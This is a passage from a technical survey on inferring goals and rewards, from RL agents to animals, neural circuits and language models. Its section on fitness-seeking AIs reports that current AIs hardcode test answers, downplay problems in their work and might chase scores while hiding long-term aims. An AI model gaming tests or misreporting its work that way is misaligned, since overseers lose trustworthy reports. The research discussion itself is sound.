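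### Goal misgeneralisation in CoinRun

The same ambiguity arises in reinforcement learning, since the rewards an agent receives in training may fit several goals. In *goal misgeneralisation*, an agent stays competent in new conditions but appears to pursue a different objective from the one its designers intended. Langosco and colleagues compare this with the kind of ambiguity in IRL that a suitable new environment could remove, which excludes ambiguity about a reward's scale.

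Langosco and colleagues trained a CoinRun agent on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps. It got a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. Because the coin always lay against a wall at the right-hand end, "get the coin", "reach the wall" and "go right" all earned the full reward. Moving the coin ruled out "get the coin" as a description of the agent's behaviour. To separate the other two, the researchers let the agent pass through the end wall. It did so all 114 times it reached the wall, and kept going right.

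Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun* and tested the agent on 50,000 levels with the coin in random places. The agent got the coin in 59.13% of them, but a simple policy that only moved or jumped to the right got it in 55.50%. The researchers think the trained agent's small advantage plausibly came from avoiding monsters and lava. A success rate is therefore weak evidence of an agent's goal unless one knows what rate the rival goal would produce.

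More varied training helps. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in just 2% of training levels, the agent pursued it far more reliably. *Goal Misgeneralization* reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level could handle coins placed anywhere. But in Langosco and colleagues' maze task, where a mouse had to find cheese, the agent kept relying on the cheese's usual location until training placed the cheese across quite a large area.

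*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* measured how much variety standard training needs in three simple maze tasks. In two of them, agents pursued the wrong goal until about 10% of training levels distinguished it from the right one. In the third, 1% was enough. Suppose returns range from 0 to 1 and pursuing the wrong goal lowers the return by 0.8 on levels that distinguish the two goals. If such levels make up 1% of training, the wrong goal lowers the average return by only 0.008, and an imperfect training process may never correct it. In an environment made up entirely of such levels, it lowers the average return by 0.8.

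The paper's remedy is to train on levels where the agent's regret is highest. If the agent ignores cheese outside the corner, those levels have high regret and appear more often in training. When the experimenters calculated the best possible return exactly, the most flexible version worked in all three tasks, even if only one training level in 100,000 distinguished the goals. But when it had to estimate that return in the most complex task, it did worse than standard training. The method also needs a training reward that is correct on the rare levels and a way to generate them.

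Armstrong and colleagues instead used ACE, a proprietary algorithm from the company Aligned AI, to construct rival reward functions. ACE compared images from training with unlabelled images from 50 new levels and produced two candidates, one corresponding to getting the coin and the other to going right. The training data alone could not have shown which candidate was correct, but a person can choose between them. An agent retrained on the coin reward got the coin in 71.70% of levels, and one that maximised the average of the two rewards got it in 65.42%.

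### Which feature gets the credit

When training is consistent with several goals, the learning algorithm still produces an agent that acts in a particular way. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) tried to predict how such agents act. They trained 108 agents to reach an object with a fixed shape and colour in a maze, such as a red cross. Twelve agents learned one goal, and 96 learned one goal and then another. Each agent was then tested on 276 pairs of objects, with 100 episodes for each pair.

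Brown and Young gave each object a score and used the same formula as at the junction, so the difference between two objects' scores sets the log odds of choosing one over the other. They fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs and correctly predicted the more popular object in 89.73% of the rest. This is a good result for inferring goals from choices, because nothing in the training required consistent preferences between objects. Inferring these preferences required watching the agents in the new mazes, since their behaviour in training could not have revealed them.

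Shape generally mattered more than colour. But in a maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues, an agent trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. The dominant feature therefore seems to depend on the network, images and training, so a rule taken from one experiment may fail in another.

Brown and Young predicted preferences from the training history alone, using a model in which each feature has its own learning speed. Suppose shape learns four times as fast as colour, and training continues until the goal is worth 5 to the agent. After training on a red cross, the cross shape is worth 4 and red is worth 1. If the next goal is a black cross, the shape is already worth 4, so the goal needs only 1 more. Shape and colour split that 1 in the same 4:1 ratio, so the shape rises to 4.8 and black is worth only 0.2. If the agent had trained on the black cross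 alone, black would have been worth 1.

The example reproduces two of their findings. Red keeps its value although it is no longer part of the goal, and the existing value of the cross shape inhibits the value of black. In the full model, training on one feature can also affect the value of another. The model used 57 fitted settings shared by 298 agents, and it predicted preferences better than the alternatives tested. A version fitted only to agents with one training stage also worked for agents with two. However, a version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well. All the agents used the same network design and training algorithm, and each training sequence was run with only one random seed.

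### Wanting the result or wanting the score

Training the CoinRun agent on levels with the coin in new places helped because reaching the coin still earned the reward. That remedy doesn't work when the unintended goal is the training score itself. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* uses *fitness-seeking* for a family of motives centred on doing well in training and evaluations, such as wanting a high reward on the current task or wanting to be deployed. The essay considers such motives plausible because they are simple and closely match the rewarded behaviour throughout training.

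Suppose an AI learns to write programs and scores a point whenever a program passes its tests. As long as the tests catch every faulty program, working programs and points always go together, so an AI whose goal is working programs can behave identically to one whose goal is points.

If some tests can be fooled, an AI that wants points will score higher than one that wants to do the tasks as intended. Suppose 1% of the tasks are so hard that an honest attempt passes only 60% of the time, while writing the expected answers into the program always passes. The AI that wants points then earns an average of 0.4 extra points per 100 tasks, and training reinforces whatever earned them. Adding more tasks of this kind would strengthen the unintended goal, whereas adding more varied levels in CoinRun weakened it.

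Redwood Research points out that current AIs routinely do things like writing test answers into their code or playing down problems in their work. This is evidence that they don't want only the intended result, but it doesn't establish what they want instead. Redwood calls their misalignment "still somewhat incoherent" and notes that an AI with hidden long-term aims could also pursue high scores while it waits for an opportunity.

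The essay predicts that fitness-seeking AIs will do poor work where nobody can check it well. But an AI may also do poor work on such tasks because it lacks the skill, having had little useful feedback on them. The essay also predicts that a fitness-seeking AI would adapt quickly to a new scoring rule, perhaps after only reading a description of it. An AI that wanted to follow its developers' instructions might do the same. The essay describes its analysis as speculative, and its predictions are best treated as ideas for experiments.

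### Demonstrators who differ

If several demonstrators pursue the same goal in different ways, their differences can help to distinguish the goal from features that usually accompany it. Suppose 40 drivers reach a town by the north road and one reaches it by the south road. An observer who pools the records may infer a reward for being on the north road. Examining each driver's record separately shows that this reward doesn't explain the driver who took the south road, while a reward for reaching the town explains all 41.

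Ovinnikov, Bykovets and Buhmann (2024), in *Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations*, turn this idea into a penalty. For each demonstrator e, it is

‖average features in e's demonstrations − average features under the model‖²

A neural network computes the features, and the penalty pushes it towards features for which one set of weights suits every demonstrator. In a small grid with three groups of demonstrators, ordinary maximum entropy IRL overfitted to the recorded paths, while adding the penalty produced a reward that reflected all the routes.

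They also tested simulated robots with ten demonstrations per task. After learning a reward, they randomly changed the robots' body masses and trained new policies on that reward. The table gives the true reward these policies earned when adversarial IRL (AIRL) was the underlying method. The smoothness penalty is an alternative that discourages abrupt changes in the reward:

| Robot | No penalty | Smoothness penalty | Invariance penalty |
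|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 581 | 1,194 | 1,880 |
| Walker | −3 | 3,388 | 4,163 |
| Hopper | 78 | 3,383 | 3,335 |
| Half-Cheetah | 2,046 | 4,389 | 4,478 |
| Humanoid | 4,452 | 1,789 | 5,108 |

The invariance penalty did best on four of the five robots, though some results varied widely between runs and its advantage on Half-Cheetah was small. Ovinnikov and colleagues also tuned the strength of the penalty separately for each robot, which is hard without knowing the true reward. Their demonstrators differed only because of random noise in their actions, and the test changed the dynamics instead of separating features that had occurred together. The experiment therefore shows that the penalty makes rewards more robust, but it is only indirect evidence that the penalty removes false credit. If every demonstrator finds the coin beside a wall, the penalty can't distinguish a reward for the coin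 from a reward for the wall.

### Rewards based on what environments share

*Inversely Learning Transferable Rewards via Abstracted States* (Gui and Doshi, 2025) looks for what several environments have in common. In one task, a four-legged robot has two disabled legs, a different pair in each environment. The leg movements differ between environments, but the torso moves in much the same way, so a reward based on the torso should transfer better.

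T-IRL automatically learns a description of states that different environments can share. A single encoder network compresses each state from any of the source environments into a short list of numbers. A separate decoder for each environment reconstructs the original states from these lists, which encourages the encoder to keep what the environments share. A classifier then compares the expert with the learner using only the compressed states, and its output trains the reward function.

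Gui and Doshi learned rewards from two source environments and used them to train a policy in a third. For the two running robots, the third environment had a different set of disabled legs. In another test, a robot arm learned from feeding a person and then had to scratch an itch on the person's arm. These are the true rewards in the third environment:

| Method | Half-Cheetah | Ant | Scratching |
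|---|---|---|---|
| T-IRL | 4,746 | 2,918 | −3.8 |
| I2L, an imitation method for changed dynamics | 4,513 | 2,585 | −10.1 |
| AIRL | 2,684 | 947 | −22.4 |
| Expert | 7,590 | 5,554 | −1.2 |

T-IRL transferred best in all three tests. Gui and Doshi note that its scores for the running robots matched or exceeded those in the source environments. But experts could also earn much more in the third environment, so T-IRL's share of the expert's score fell from 79–87% to 63% for Half-Cheetah and from 82–89% to 53% for Ant. In the robot-arm tasks, the simulator also gave its own rewards when an attempt ended, so the policy didn't depend on the inferred reward alone.

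The method assumes that whatever the source environments share is what matters, but when there are only two, they may also share a lot that is irrelevant.

### Rewards that work away from the demonstrations

A learned reward can fail when the agent starts somewhere new, even if the features are familiar. In *BC-IRL*, Szot, Zhang and colleagues (2023) studied a point that had to move to the centre of a square. Maximum entropy methods, given four demonstrated paths, learned a high reward along those paths and little useful reward elsewhere. Such a reward can distinguish the expert's behaviour from other behaviour, but it doesn't guide a new agent to the centre if that agent starts far from the paths.

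BC-IRL judges a reward by the policy it produces. The algorithm repeats two steps:

1. It improves the policy a little using the current reward, while the policy explores the environment.
2. It compares the policy's actions with the expert's in the demonstrated states, and changes the reward so that the first step would have brought them closer together.

To make the second change, the algorithm calculates how each parameter of the reward affected the policy update. Because the policy explores, the reward must also guide it outside the demonstrated states. For the moving point, the learned reward rose towards the centre from all sides. In difficult tests with new starting points and goals, policies trained on BC-IRL's rewards succeeded more than twice as often as those from the comparison methods.

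This makes the reward more useful for training, though not necessarily closer to what the expert wants. An expert who cares only about being at the centre and one who also enjoys getting closer to it would take the same paths. BC-IRL selects the reward that trains a new agent well. It also can't determine how much each of two features contributes to the reward if they always occur together, because exploring the same environment won't separate them.

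### A stated reward as evidence

A designer can leave the same kinds of gap when writing a reward by hand. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) imagine that Alice writes a reward for a robot that should reach a target quickly and prefer dirt paths to grass. The places she has in mind have no lava, so she doesn't mention it. A robot that takes her reward literally may later drive through lava.

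Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose that the robot treat the stated reward as evidence about the setting Alice wrote it for. Let w̃ be the weights she wrote and w the weights she really wants. Their model is

P(w̃ | w, training environment) ∝ exp(βw · φ̃)

Here φ̃ is the average feature totals that a robot would collect in the training environment if it followed w̃. Under this model, Alice is likely to write a reward that leads to good behaviour there, and β sets how reliably she does so. Bayes' theorem then gives a distribution over w. Since φ̃ contains no lava, the distribution for lava's weight stays at the prior, whatever number Alice's formula gives it.

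The exact calculation requires comparing w̃ with every other reward Alice could have written. A simpler approximation is to compute how a robot with reward w̃ would behave in the training environment, treat this behaviour as β expert demonstrations, and apply maximum entropy IRL. Under this approximation, a written reward gives no more information about lava than watching a robot in an environment without lava.

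The robot still needs a way to act on its uncertainty. Averaging over the possible rewards would ignore it, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues sample several sets of weights and choose the path that maximises

Σₜ minᵢ wᵢ · φ(sₜ)

A risk-averse planner can give each state the lowest reward that any sampled reward function assigns to it. If the sampled weights for lava are −5, 0 and 5, the robot plans as if lava were worth −5. This rule needs a reference point, because adding a different constant to each sampled reward function doesn't change which behaviour is best under that function, but can change which function is lowest in a given state, and so change the plan. In preliminary tests, comparing each state with the average features of the training environment worked best. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes the general aim as choosing actions whose reward varies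 little across the plausible reward functions.

In the experiments, the training maps had dirt and grass, and 5% of the squares in the test maps were lava. The cautious robot entered lava less often than the literal one, even when it had no lava detector and worked from 50 raw measurements per square. Both robots did much worse when they saw only the output of a classifier that had been trained on dirt, grass and targets and could mistake lava for a target.

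Another test used two sensors that had always agreed in training, where both identified the terrain correctly. In the test, one sensor classified lava as grass and the other classified it as a target. The literal robot could be drawn to the lava squares, while the cautious one went to a target that both sensors identified correctly.

Caution would also make the robot avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold, for the same reason that it avoids lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that asking the designer further questions will be key. The method also depends on its prior including something close to the true reward. If the robot described terrain only by amounts of red, green and blue, for example, a weighted sum of those amounts probably couldn't express what Alice wants.

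### Optimising an inferred reward

Optimising an inferred reward creates a shift of its own, because a planner tends to find the places where the score is too high.

Suppose a robot usually does a job in a way that has a true reward of 0.9, and the inferred reward is also 0.9. In one run out of 1,000, it takes a shortcut that has a true reward of 0 but an inferred reward of 1. The average error in the training data is 0.001. A robot that maximises the inferred reward takes the shortcut every time, so its regret is 0.9, which is 900 times the average error.

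Regret is at most the average error under the truly best policy plus the average error under the new policy. If a policy makes some behaviour C times as common as in the training data, the error under that policy can be up to C times the training error. Here the new policy makes the shortcut 1,000 times as common. A small enough training error would still guarantee low regret if the data covered every possible behaviour, but the error might have to be tiny. Four actions and ten steps give over a million action sequences. If the data cover them evenly, overrating one sequence by a full point adds less than a millionth to the average error.

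A common precaution is to penalise the new policy for moving away from the one that produced the data. If the penalty is λ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two, the best new policy is

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(inferred reward / λ)

In the shortcut example, the results depend heavily on λ:

| Penalty strength λ | Runs that take the shortcut | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.3% | 0.002 |
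| 0.02 | 13% | 0.12 |
| 0.01 | 96% | 0.86 |
| 0 | 100% | 0.90 |

When the inferred rewards differ from each other by at most b, no behaviour becomes more than exp(b/λ) times as common. Since the new policy must score at least as well as the old one on the inferred reward, its true return can be lower by at most

ε × (1 + exp(b/λ))

where ε is the average error in the training data. This guarantee is useful if the old policy was already acceptable, the inferred reward has a limited range and λ is not much smaller than that range. A large λ also keeps the new policy close to the old one, so it limits the improvement as well as the damage.

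Without a limit on the inferred reward, no fixed λ is safe. Suppose λ = 1 and the inferred reward is correct except for one harmful behaviour, which occurs once in a million training runs. This behaviour is really worth −5 and everything else is worth 0, but the inferred reward overrates the behaviour by 28 points, valuing it at 23. The average error is only 0.000028, yet the new policy will choose the harmful behaviour more than 99.9% of the time.

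## Inferring what animals and neural circuits optimise

Natural selection favours animals that leave more surviving offspring, so an animal's fitness function is roughly its expected reproductive success. But animals rarely act on reproductive success itself. They respond to cues such as hunger, warmth or the size of an egg, which correlated with reproductive success in their ancestors' habitats. A biologist who infers a reward function from an animal's behaviour therefore finds at most a proxy for fitness, which can stop correlating with fitness when the habitat changes.

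Birds choosing which eggs to incubate often prefer the largest, which is probably a good rule in the wild. Under artificial conditions, the same rule can lead them to try to incubate objects too large to be eggs. Someone who watched only natural nests would have trouble telling whether a bird prefers big eggs or eggs likely to produce healthy chicks.

### Fitness and the animal's own goal

Much of what an animal does affects its reproduction only indirectly, by changing its state. To analyse such actions, Houston and McNamara start with how the animal's state at the end of a period affects its future reproductive success, then work backwards to find the best action at each earlier time. They call the link between final state and future success a reward function, although it describes fitness and not what the animal pursues.

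Suppose a small bird with five units of fat at dusk has a 60% chance of surviving the night, a bird with six units has an 80% chance, and a survivor raises two chicks on average. The sixth unit is then worth 0.4 chicks, which may justify feeding late in the day when hawks are about. If milder winters raise the chances to 97% and 98%, the sixth unit is worth only 0.02 chicks, but a bird with the same appetite as before would still take the risk.

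The behavioural biologists David McFarland and Alasdair Houston distinguished between an animal's *cost function* and its *goal function*. The cost function describes the real risks and burdens that the environment imposes, and the goal function is what the animal's behaviour optimises. The two would match in an animal perfectly adapted to its habitat. A mild winter changes the cost function at once, but the goal function may take many generations to adjust.

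McFarland also suggested working backwards from behaviour to the goal function, an approach he called "reverse optimization". According to *Generalized Inverse Optimal Control and its Application in Biology* (2024), biologists have traditionally found objective functions by repeatedly guessing one, building a model and running experiments.

Inferring fitness from behaviour requires a further assumption. Teichmann, Alonso and Broom (2015), in *A Reward-driven Model of Darwinian Fitness*, assume that a predator's population is stable, so the energy it gets from prey must equal the energy it uses. If a predator uses 100 units of energy while eating 20 harmless prey, each must be worth 5 units. Toxic prey must be worth more, to make up for the effects of the poison. But if the population is shrinking, the prey are worth less than this calculation implies. The assumption is least safe just after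 a habitat has changed, and Teichmann and colleagues explored it only in a mathematical model.

### What honeybees maximise

A honeybee carries nectar home in its crop, a pouch that holds about 55 of the small drops used in an experiment by Schmid-Hempel, Kacelnik and Houston (1985), in *Honeybees maximize efficiency by not filling their crop*. Bees often fly home with the crop partly empty even when plenty of nectar is left. This is puzzling if they are trying to collect energy as fast as possible, so the researchers compared two possible objectives:

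net rate = (energy gained − energy spent) / time

efficiency = (energy gained − energy spent) / energy spent

The experimenters trained twelve bees to visit three artificial flowers 30 metres from the hive. Each flower held one microlitre of sugar solution, containing about 10 joules of energy, and was refilled after every visit. The experimenters used a sliding cover to control how long each bee had to fly between flowers, from an average of 3.9 seconds for one bee to 49.9 seconds for another. Each bee made eight trips, and the analysis used the last four.

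With 20 seconds between flowers, an unloaded bee spends about 0.67 joules on each of these flights. Every drop already in the crop adds about 0.01 joules, so each further flower costs slightly more than the one before. Using the average times for the twelve bees, their model gives:

| Flowers visited before flying home | Net rate (milliwatts) | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | 200 | 9.9 |
| 55 | 245 | 8.7 |

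A bee that maximises its net rate should fill its crop, and one that maximises efficiency should leave after 19 flowers. When Schmid-Hempel and colleagues used each bee's own flight and handling times to predict its load, the efficiency predictions did not differ significantly from the observed loads, while the net-rate predictions were clearly too high. Efficiency still fitted better than net rate when they doubled or halved the assumed energy costs. However, the bees varied their loads less than the efficiency model predicted.

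Their explanation for why selection would favour efficiency is that flying wears out worker bees. If a bee can use only 1,000 joules before it wears out, it brings home a net 9,900 joules by leaving after 19 flowers on each trip, and 8,700 by filling its crop. Efficiency is then a better proxy than net rate for what the hive gets from each worker. But if new predators killed most workers long before they wore out, time would be the scarce resource, and bees that still maximised efficiency would bring home less than bees that maximised their net rate.

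Kacelnik, Houston and Schmid-Hempel (1986), in *Central-place foraging in honey bees*, acknowledged that they had come up with this explanation after seeing the results. They therefore tested the two objectives on an experiment by Josué Núñez, who had varied the nectar flow and placed the food between 100 and 2,000 metres from the hive. To adapt the model to the longer flights, they assumed that the load slowed the bee from 8 metres per second when empty to 5 when full.

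The exact amount of energy bees use to carry nectar was uncertain, so they varied it and looked for values that made each objective fit Núñez's data. Net rate fitted only if carrying nectar took more energy than is physiologically plausible, while efficiency fitted at plausible values. They called this a variant of "inverse optimality". It is a weaker test than predicting the loads in advance, because they chose the energy value using the new data, but it can still count against an objective, as it did against net rate.

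The efficiency model also predicted that, at intermediate flows, crops would be full once the food was slightly more than 1,000 metres away. This fits Núñez's earlier finding that loads increased with distance only up to 1,000 metres. At high flows, the model wrongly predicted full crops at every distance. The bees' loads levelled off below the maximum when the food was 600 metres away or closer.

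Both honeybee studies assume that bees use more energy in flight when they carry heavier loads. But *Changes in the metabolic rate of the foraging honeybee* reports that among bees with the same crop weight, those at richer food sources used more energy. It concludes that the efficiency hypothesis "loses support" because the weight carried doesn't determine how much energy foraging uses. A wrong assumption about energy use can lead an observer to infer the wrong objective, much as an error about the dynamics can in IRL. Núñez had suggested that bees return early to exchange information about other food sources. Comparing two energy-based objectives could not have revealed such a goal, and Kacelnik and colleagues point out that failing to reject a model doesn't prove it right.

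### Worms on a temperature gradient

The honeybee researchers compared two objectives they had chosen beforehand. IRL can search a much larger set, but the worm and mouse studies below mostly test their results on held-out parts of the same recordings, whereas the second honeybee study moved the bees to new conditions.

Yamaguchi, Naoki and colleagues (2018), in *Identification of animal behavioral strategies by inverse reinforcement learning*, studied the roundworm *C. elegans*. Worms raised at a certain temperature later seek it out if they had food there and avoid it if they didn't. The researchers raised worms at 20°C, put 80 to 150 at a time on a plate that was warmer at one end, and tracked them for an hour. Each plate ranged from 14 to 20°C, 17 to 23°C or 20 to 26°C.

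A worm can't perceive its position on the plate, so they described its state by the temperature and how fast the temperature was changing. They also needed a model of what a worm does without steering, and assumed that it carries on in roughly the same direction with some random drift. If p(s′ | s) is the probability of moving from state s to s′ in this way, a steering worm moves with probability

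π(s′ | s) ∝ p(s′ | s) exp(v(s′))

where v is the value of a state, counting both future rewards and the cost of steering. If a worm would drift into either of two states with equal probability and one has a value higher by 1, it ends up there 73% of the time. Yamaguchi and colleagues chose the values that made the recorded movements most likely, with a penalty for large differences between neighbouring states. The reward then follows from the values:

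r(s) = v(s) − log Σ p(s′ | s) exp(v(s′))

For fed worms, the value was highest at a steady 20°C. They preferred warming states below that temperature and cooling states above it. They also tended to move along lines of constant temperature, a habit biologists already knew about. Starved worms kept this habit but avoided 20°C, and responded only to the temperature, not to how it was changing.

The researchers checked the result by fitting the model to eight ninths of the data and predicting the rest, repeating this for each ninth. Including the rate of change improved the predictions significantly. Simulated worms that started at 15, 20 or 25°C gathered around 20°C, like the real ones. These checks tested predictions under familiar conditions. Inferring the reward from two of the plates and predicting behaviour on the third would have been a stricter test.

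A separate set of values was fitted to the starved worms. The reward inferred from fed worms would have wrongly predicted that starved worms would head for 20°C. A reward that transfers between the two groups would have to include hunger as part of the worm's state.

In another experiment, the researchers removed particular neurons, including a pair called AFD that earlier recordings had linked to changes in temperature. Worms without AFD no longer responded to whether it was getting warmer or cooler. This is stronger evidence that normal worms use this information than a model's good fit to their behaviour. But the worms without AFD also moved towards the cold, so the method assigned higher values to lower temperatures. They may have come to prefer the cold, or they may have lost the ability to find 20°C.

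### Mice whose goals change

A thirsty mouse stops wanting water once it has drunk enough, so a single fixed reward for each place can't explain a whole trip. Ashwood, Jha and Pillow (2022), in *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior*, let the reward vary over time by building it from a few *goal maps*:

rₜ(s) = α₁(t)u₁(s) + α₂(t)u₂(s) + …

Each map u gives a reward to every place, and its weight α sets how much the map matters at time t. A prior keeps the weights from changing abruptly. The algorithm starts with random maps and weights, then improves them in turn, holding one fixed while it improves the other. The behavioural model is maximum causal entropy, as in many of the engineering methods.

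They applied this to recordings of two groups of ten mice that had explored a dark labyrinth with 127 junctions and end points for seven hours. One group was thirsty and could find water at one end point. For these mice, the method found one map centred on the water and another centred on the entrance to their home cage. The water was more rewarding at first, but home became more rewarding after about six seconds. The other group had free access to water outside the labyrinth and none inside. For these mice, the method found a home map and an "explore" map. The explore map gave a low reward to home and positive rewards to many places in the labyrinth, especially one near the entrance.

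The model predicted held-out trips much better than methods with a fixed reward. However, each mouse had made over a hundred trips, and Ashwood and colleagues used a clustering algorithm to select about 200 similar ones from each group before fitting the model. The held-out trips therefore resembled the ones used for fitting, and the inferred rewards describe one common kind of trip.

A reward that changes with time can also reflect a variable the observer left out of the state, such as whether the mouse has drunk. Both explanations fit trips on which the mouse always finds water, so distinguishing them requires a new condition, like a dry water port. If the mouse's goals follow the clock, it will still head home after about six seconds, but if it goes home because it has drunk, it will keep looking for water.

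*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency* (2025) lets rewards depend on what the animal did earlier. It divides a long recording into short stretches, each with its own reward function. On simulated and real animal behaviour, the method outperformed versions that ignored the animal's history.

*Inferring the evolving objectives that organize animal behavior* (Jha, Shi and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to goals that switch suddenly or change gradually with experience. Mice hunting crickets switched between a few objectives within a single hunt. In mice learning a labyrinth with cues, the inferred rewards changed as learning progressed. In both cases the models predicted held-out actions, and simulations over longer periods reproduced key features of the animals' performance. Simulating longer periods is a harder test than predicting one action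 at a time, because small errors can accumulate, but the simulated mice still faced the same task as the real ones.

*Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Collective Animal Movement* (2020) studied guppies in groups and inferred their *costs-to-go*, the total cost a fish can expect from its current state onwards. The fish tended to align with their neighbours, but seemed to have no preference among differences in direction from 15 degrees on one side to 45 on the other. Like the map of attraction that Cobb and colleagues drew from a lion's tracks, a cost-to-go depends on both what the animal wants and what its surroundings allow, so it could change if someone rearranged the tank.

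*Learning swarm behaviour from a flock of homing pigeons* (2026) assumes that the birds minimise a weighted sum of known costs, and looks for the weights under which the flight paths satisfy the mathematical conditions for an optimum. The method can't discover a cost that the researchers left out of the sum.

### Inferring beliefs and rewards together

Animals often have to act on uncertain or mistaken beliefs about where they are. In one neuroscience task, a target called a firefly appears briefly in a virtual world, and the animal must travel to where it saw the target and stop there. The animal can judge its own movement only roughly, from the ground passing by.

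Suppose an animal stops 2 metres short of a firefly 10 metres away. It might overestimate its speed by 25% and believe it has arrived, or it might dislike the effort of going further. Testing other distances helps to separate the two explanations. An animal that overestimates its speed by 25% will stop 20% short at every distance, such as 1 metre short of a target 5 metres away. An animal that judges its speed correctly but dislikes effort may go all the way to near targets and ignore distant ones.

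Daptardar, Schrater and Pitkow (2019), in *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics*, turn this kind of reasoning into an algorithm. They assume that an animal acts optimally according to its own model of the task, which may be wrong. A list of parameters θ describes the animal's rewards, how it thinks its actions move it, and how noisy it thinks its senses are. The method has three steps:

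1. Train a single neural network to act well for every value of θ in a chosen range. This avoids solving a new control problem for each candidate.
2. For a candidate θ, estimate what the animal sensed and therefore what it believed at each moment.
3. Calculate how probable the recorded actions are given those beliefs, adjust θ to make them more probable, and repeat from step 2.

In the simplest version of the task, the agent moves along a line and gets no information about its movement after the start. Its belief about its position relative to the target has a mean μ and a variance σ², which change with each action a:

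μ → μ + g·a

σ² → σ² + σ₀²

Here g is how far the agent thinks one unit of action takes it, and σ₀² is the uncertainty that each step adds. An agent with a large σ₀² soon loses track of where it is.

Because behaviour alone can't determine both beliefs and rewards, inverse rational control limits the agent's possible false beliefs to a few parameters, whereas Wei and colleagues used a prior. In tests with simulated agents, the method recovered these parameters about as accurately as the limited data allowed. In the two-dimensional version, it also closely tracked the agents' changing beliefs about the firefly's position.

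The simulated agents belonged to the family that the method assumes, and a real animal may not. The method will always find some θ that makes the animal look rational, and Daptardar and colleagues say that a fit to real data wouldn't show that the model describes the animal. Their experiments also didn't test whether the inferred rewards still hold when the task changes. Such a test would be possible because the method separates beliefs from rewards. For instance, if an animal stops short of a target because it misjudges its speed, accurate feedback about its speed should let it reach the target without any change in its reward.

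### The function of a neural circuit

Neuroscientists can also ask what a group of neurons optimises. They usually guess a circuit's function, work out how an ideal circuit would perform it, and compare this with recordings. Chalk, Tkacik and Marre (2021), in *Inferring the function performed by a recurrent neural network*, instead infer the function from the circuit's activity. Neurons in a recurrent network affect one another, and the researchers treat each one as an agent. Its state is the activity of the whole network plus any outside input, its action is to fire or stay silent, and its policy is the probability of firing in each state.

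All the neurons share one reward function, which gives a number to each combination of network activity and input. The network doesn't have to receive a reward signal, because the function only describes which patterns of activity are useful for the circuit's task. Chalk and colleagues assume that the neurons maximise

average reward − λ × information that the neurons encode about their inputs

The second term is a *coding cost*, which limits how much a neuron's firing can depend on the rest of the network and the outside input. It also makes the inverse problem solvable, in the same way that noise makes an agent's preferences visible. If there is no outside input, the reward for a pattern of activity is, up to its scale and an added constant, the sum over all neurons of

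log [P(the neuron's activity, given the others) / P(the neuron's activity overall)]

For example, if a neuron fires half the time overall but 90% of the time when its neighbours fire, then firing with them contributes log(0.9/0.5), or about 0.59, to the reward, and staying silent while they fire contributes log(0.1/0.5), or about −1.61. The formula gives high rewards to patterns in which the neurons do what the rest of the network makes likely. If the network receives outside input, the method has to search for the reward that makes the recorded activity most likely.

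The first test was a simulated network of eight neurons, trained to have exactly two neurons fire for one input and six for another. This rule is hard to see in how individual neurons fire, but the inferred rewards clustered around two values, with the higher one for exactly the patterns the rule required.

Chalk and colleagues then used the inferred reward to predict how the network would adapt if one input became more common or if some neurons died. The more activity they recorded, the closer their predictions came to networks that had adapted optimally to the same changes. In a second simulation, seven neurons had to signal whether at least four of seven pixels were on. Using the inferred reward, they predicted that the neurons would split into two types with different average firing rates when the pixels came on less often.

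Eight neurons have only 256 possible patterns of activity, but 100 neurons have about 10³⁰, far too many to estimate a reward for each. The observer therefore has to assume a simpler form for the reward in larger networks. The researchers compared three such assumptions on a ring of twelve neurons, which earned a reward when exactly four adjacent neurons fired together: that only a few patterns have a reward, that the reward depends on pairs of neurons, and that it depends only on how many neurons fire.

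All three fit the true reward reasonably well, averaged over the patterns the network visited. But only the first two predicted how the network's activity would change when the coding cost increased. An observer who had checked only the original conditions could have chosen the third without noticing that it failed to predict this change.

These tests used new conditions, but only in simulations in which the researchers knew that the network was optimal and had fully adapted. In a living brain, neurons may optimise different objectives. The model also doesn't separately include penalties such as the energy neurons need to fire, so the method would treat that energy penalty as part of the reward. Chalk and colleagues also warn that predicting how a circuit adapts may require recordings from several environments, because recordings from one environment may not identify the reward, just as an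 agent's behaviour in one environment may not.

If a real circuit didn't change as predicted after losing some of its cells, the inferred reward might be wrong, or the circuit might not have finished adapting. To tell these apart, Chalk and colleagues suggest looking at the direction of the change. If the inferred reward is right, even partial adaptation should increase the reward the circuit achieves under the new conditions.

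## Recovering the objective of a trained language model

Researchers can do things with a language model that are impossible with a mouse or a living brain. They can sample as many outputs as they like, read the exact probability of each, and train a fresh copy of the model on the inferred reward to see how it behaves. They can also choose the original training reward themselves and check the inferred reward against it.

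### Text as a sequence of decisions

A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. *Generalist Reward Models* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a Markov decision process. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and the policy is the model's probability for each possible token. The dynamics add the chosen token to the text.

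When a language model writes, each token it chooses is added to the text so far. The observer therefore knows the dynamics exactly, and because each action has only one outcome, redistributing reward over next states creates no ambiguity. Potential shaping still does, because there is only one way to reach any given piece of text. Adding 5 to the reward for a token and subtracting 5 from the reward for every token that could follow it leaves the model's choices unchanged. Behaviour can reveal at most the total reward of each complete response, up to a constant for each prompt, so it can't show how that total is divided among the tokens.

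Many researchers therefore ignore the individual tokens and treat a whole response as a single action. The problem then has only one step and is called a *contextual bandit*.

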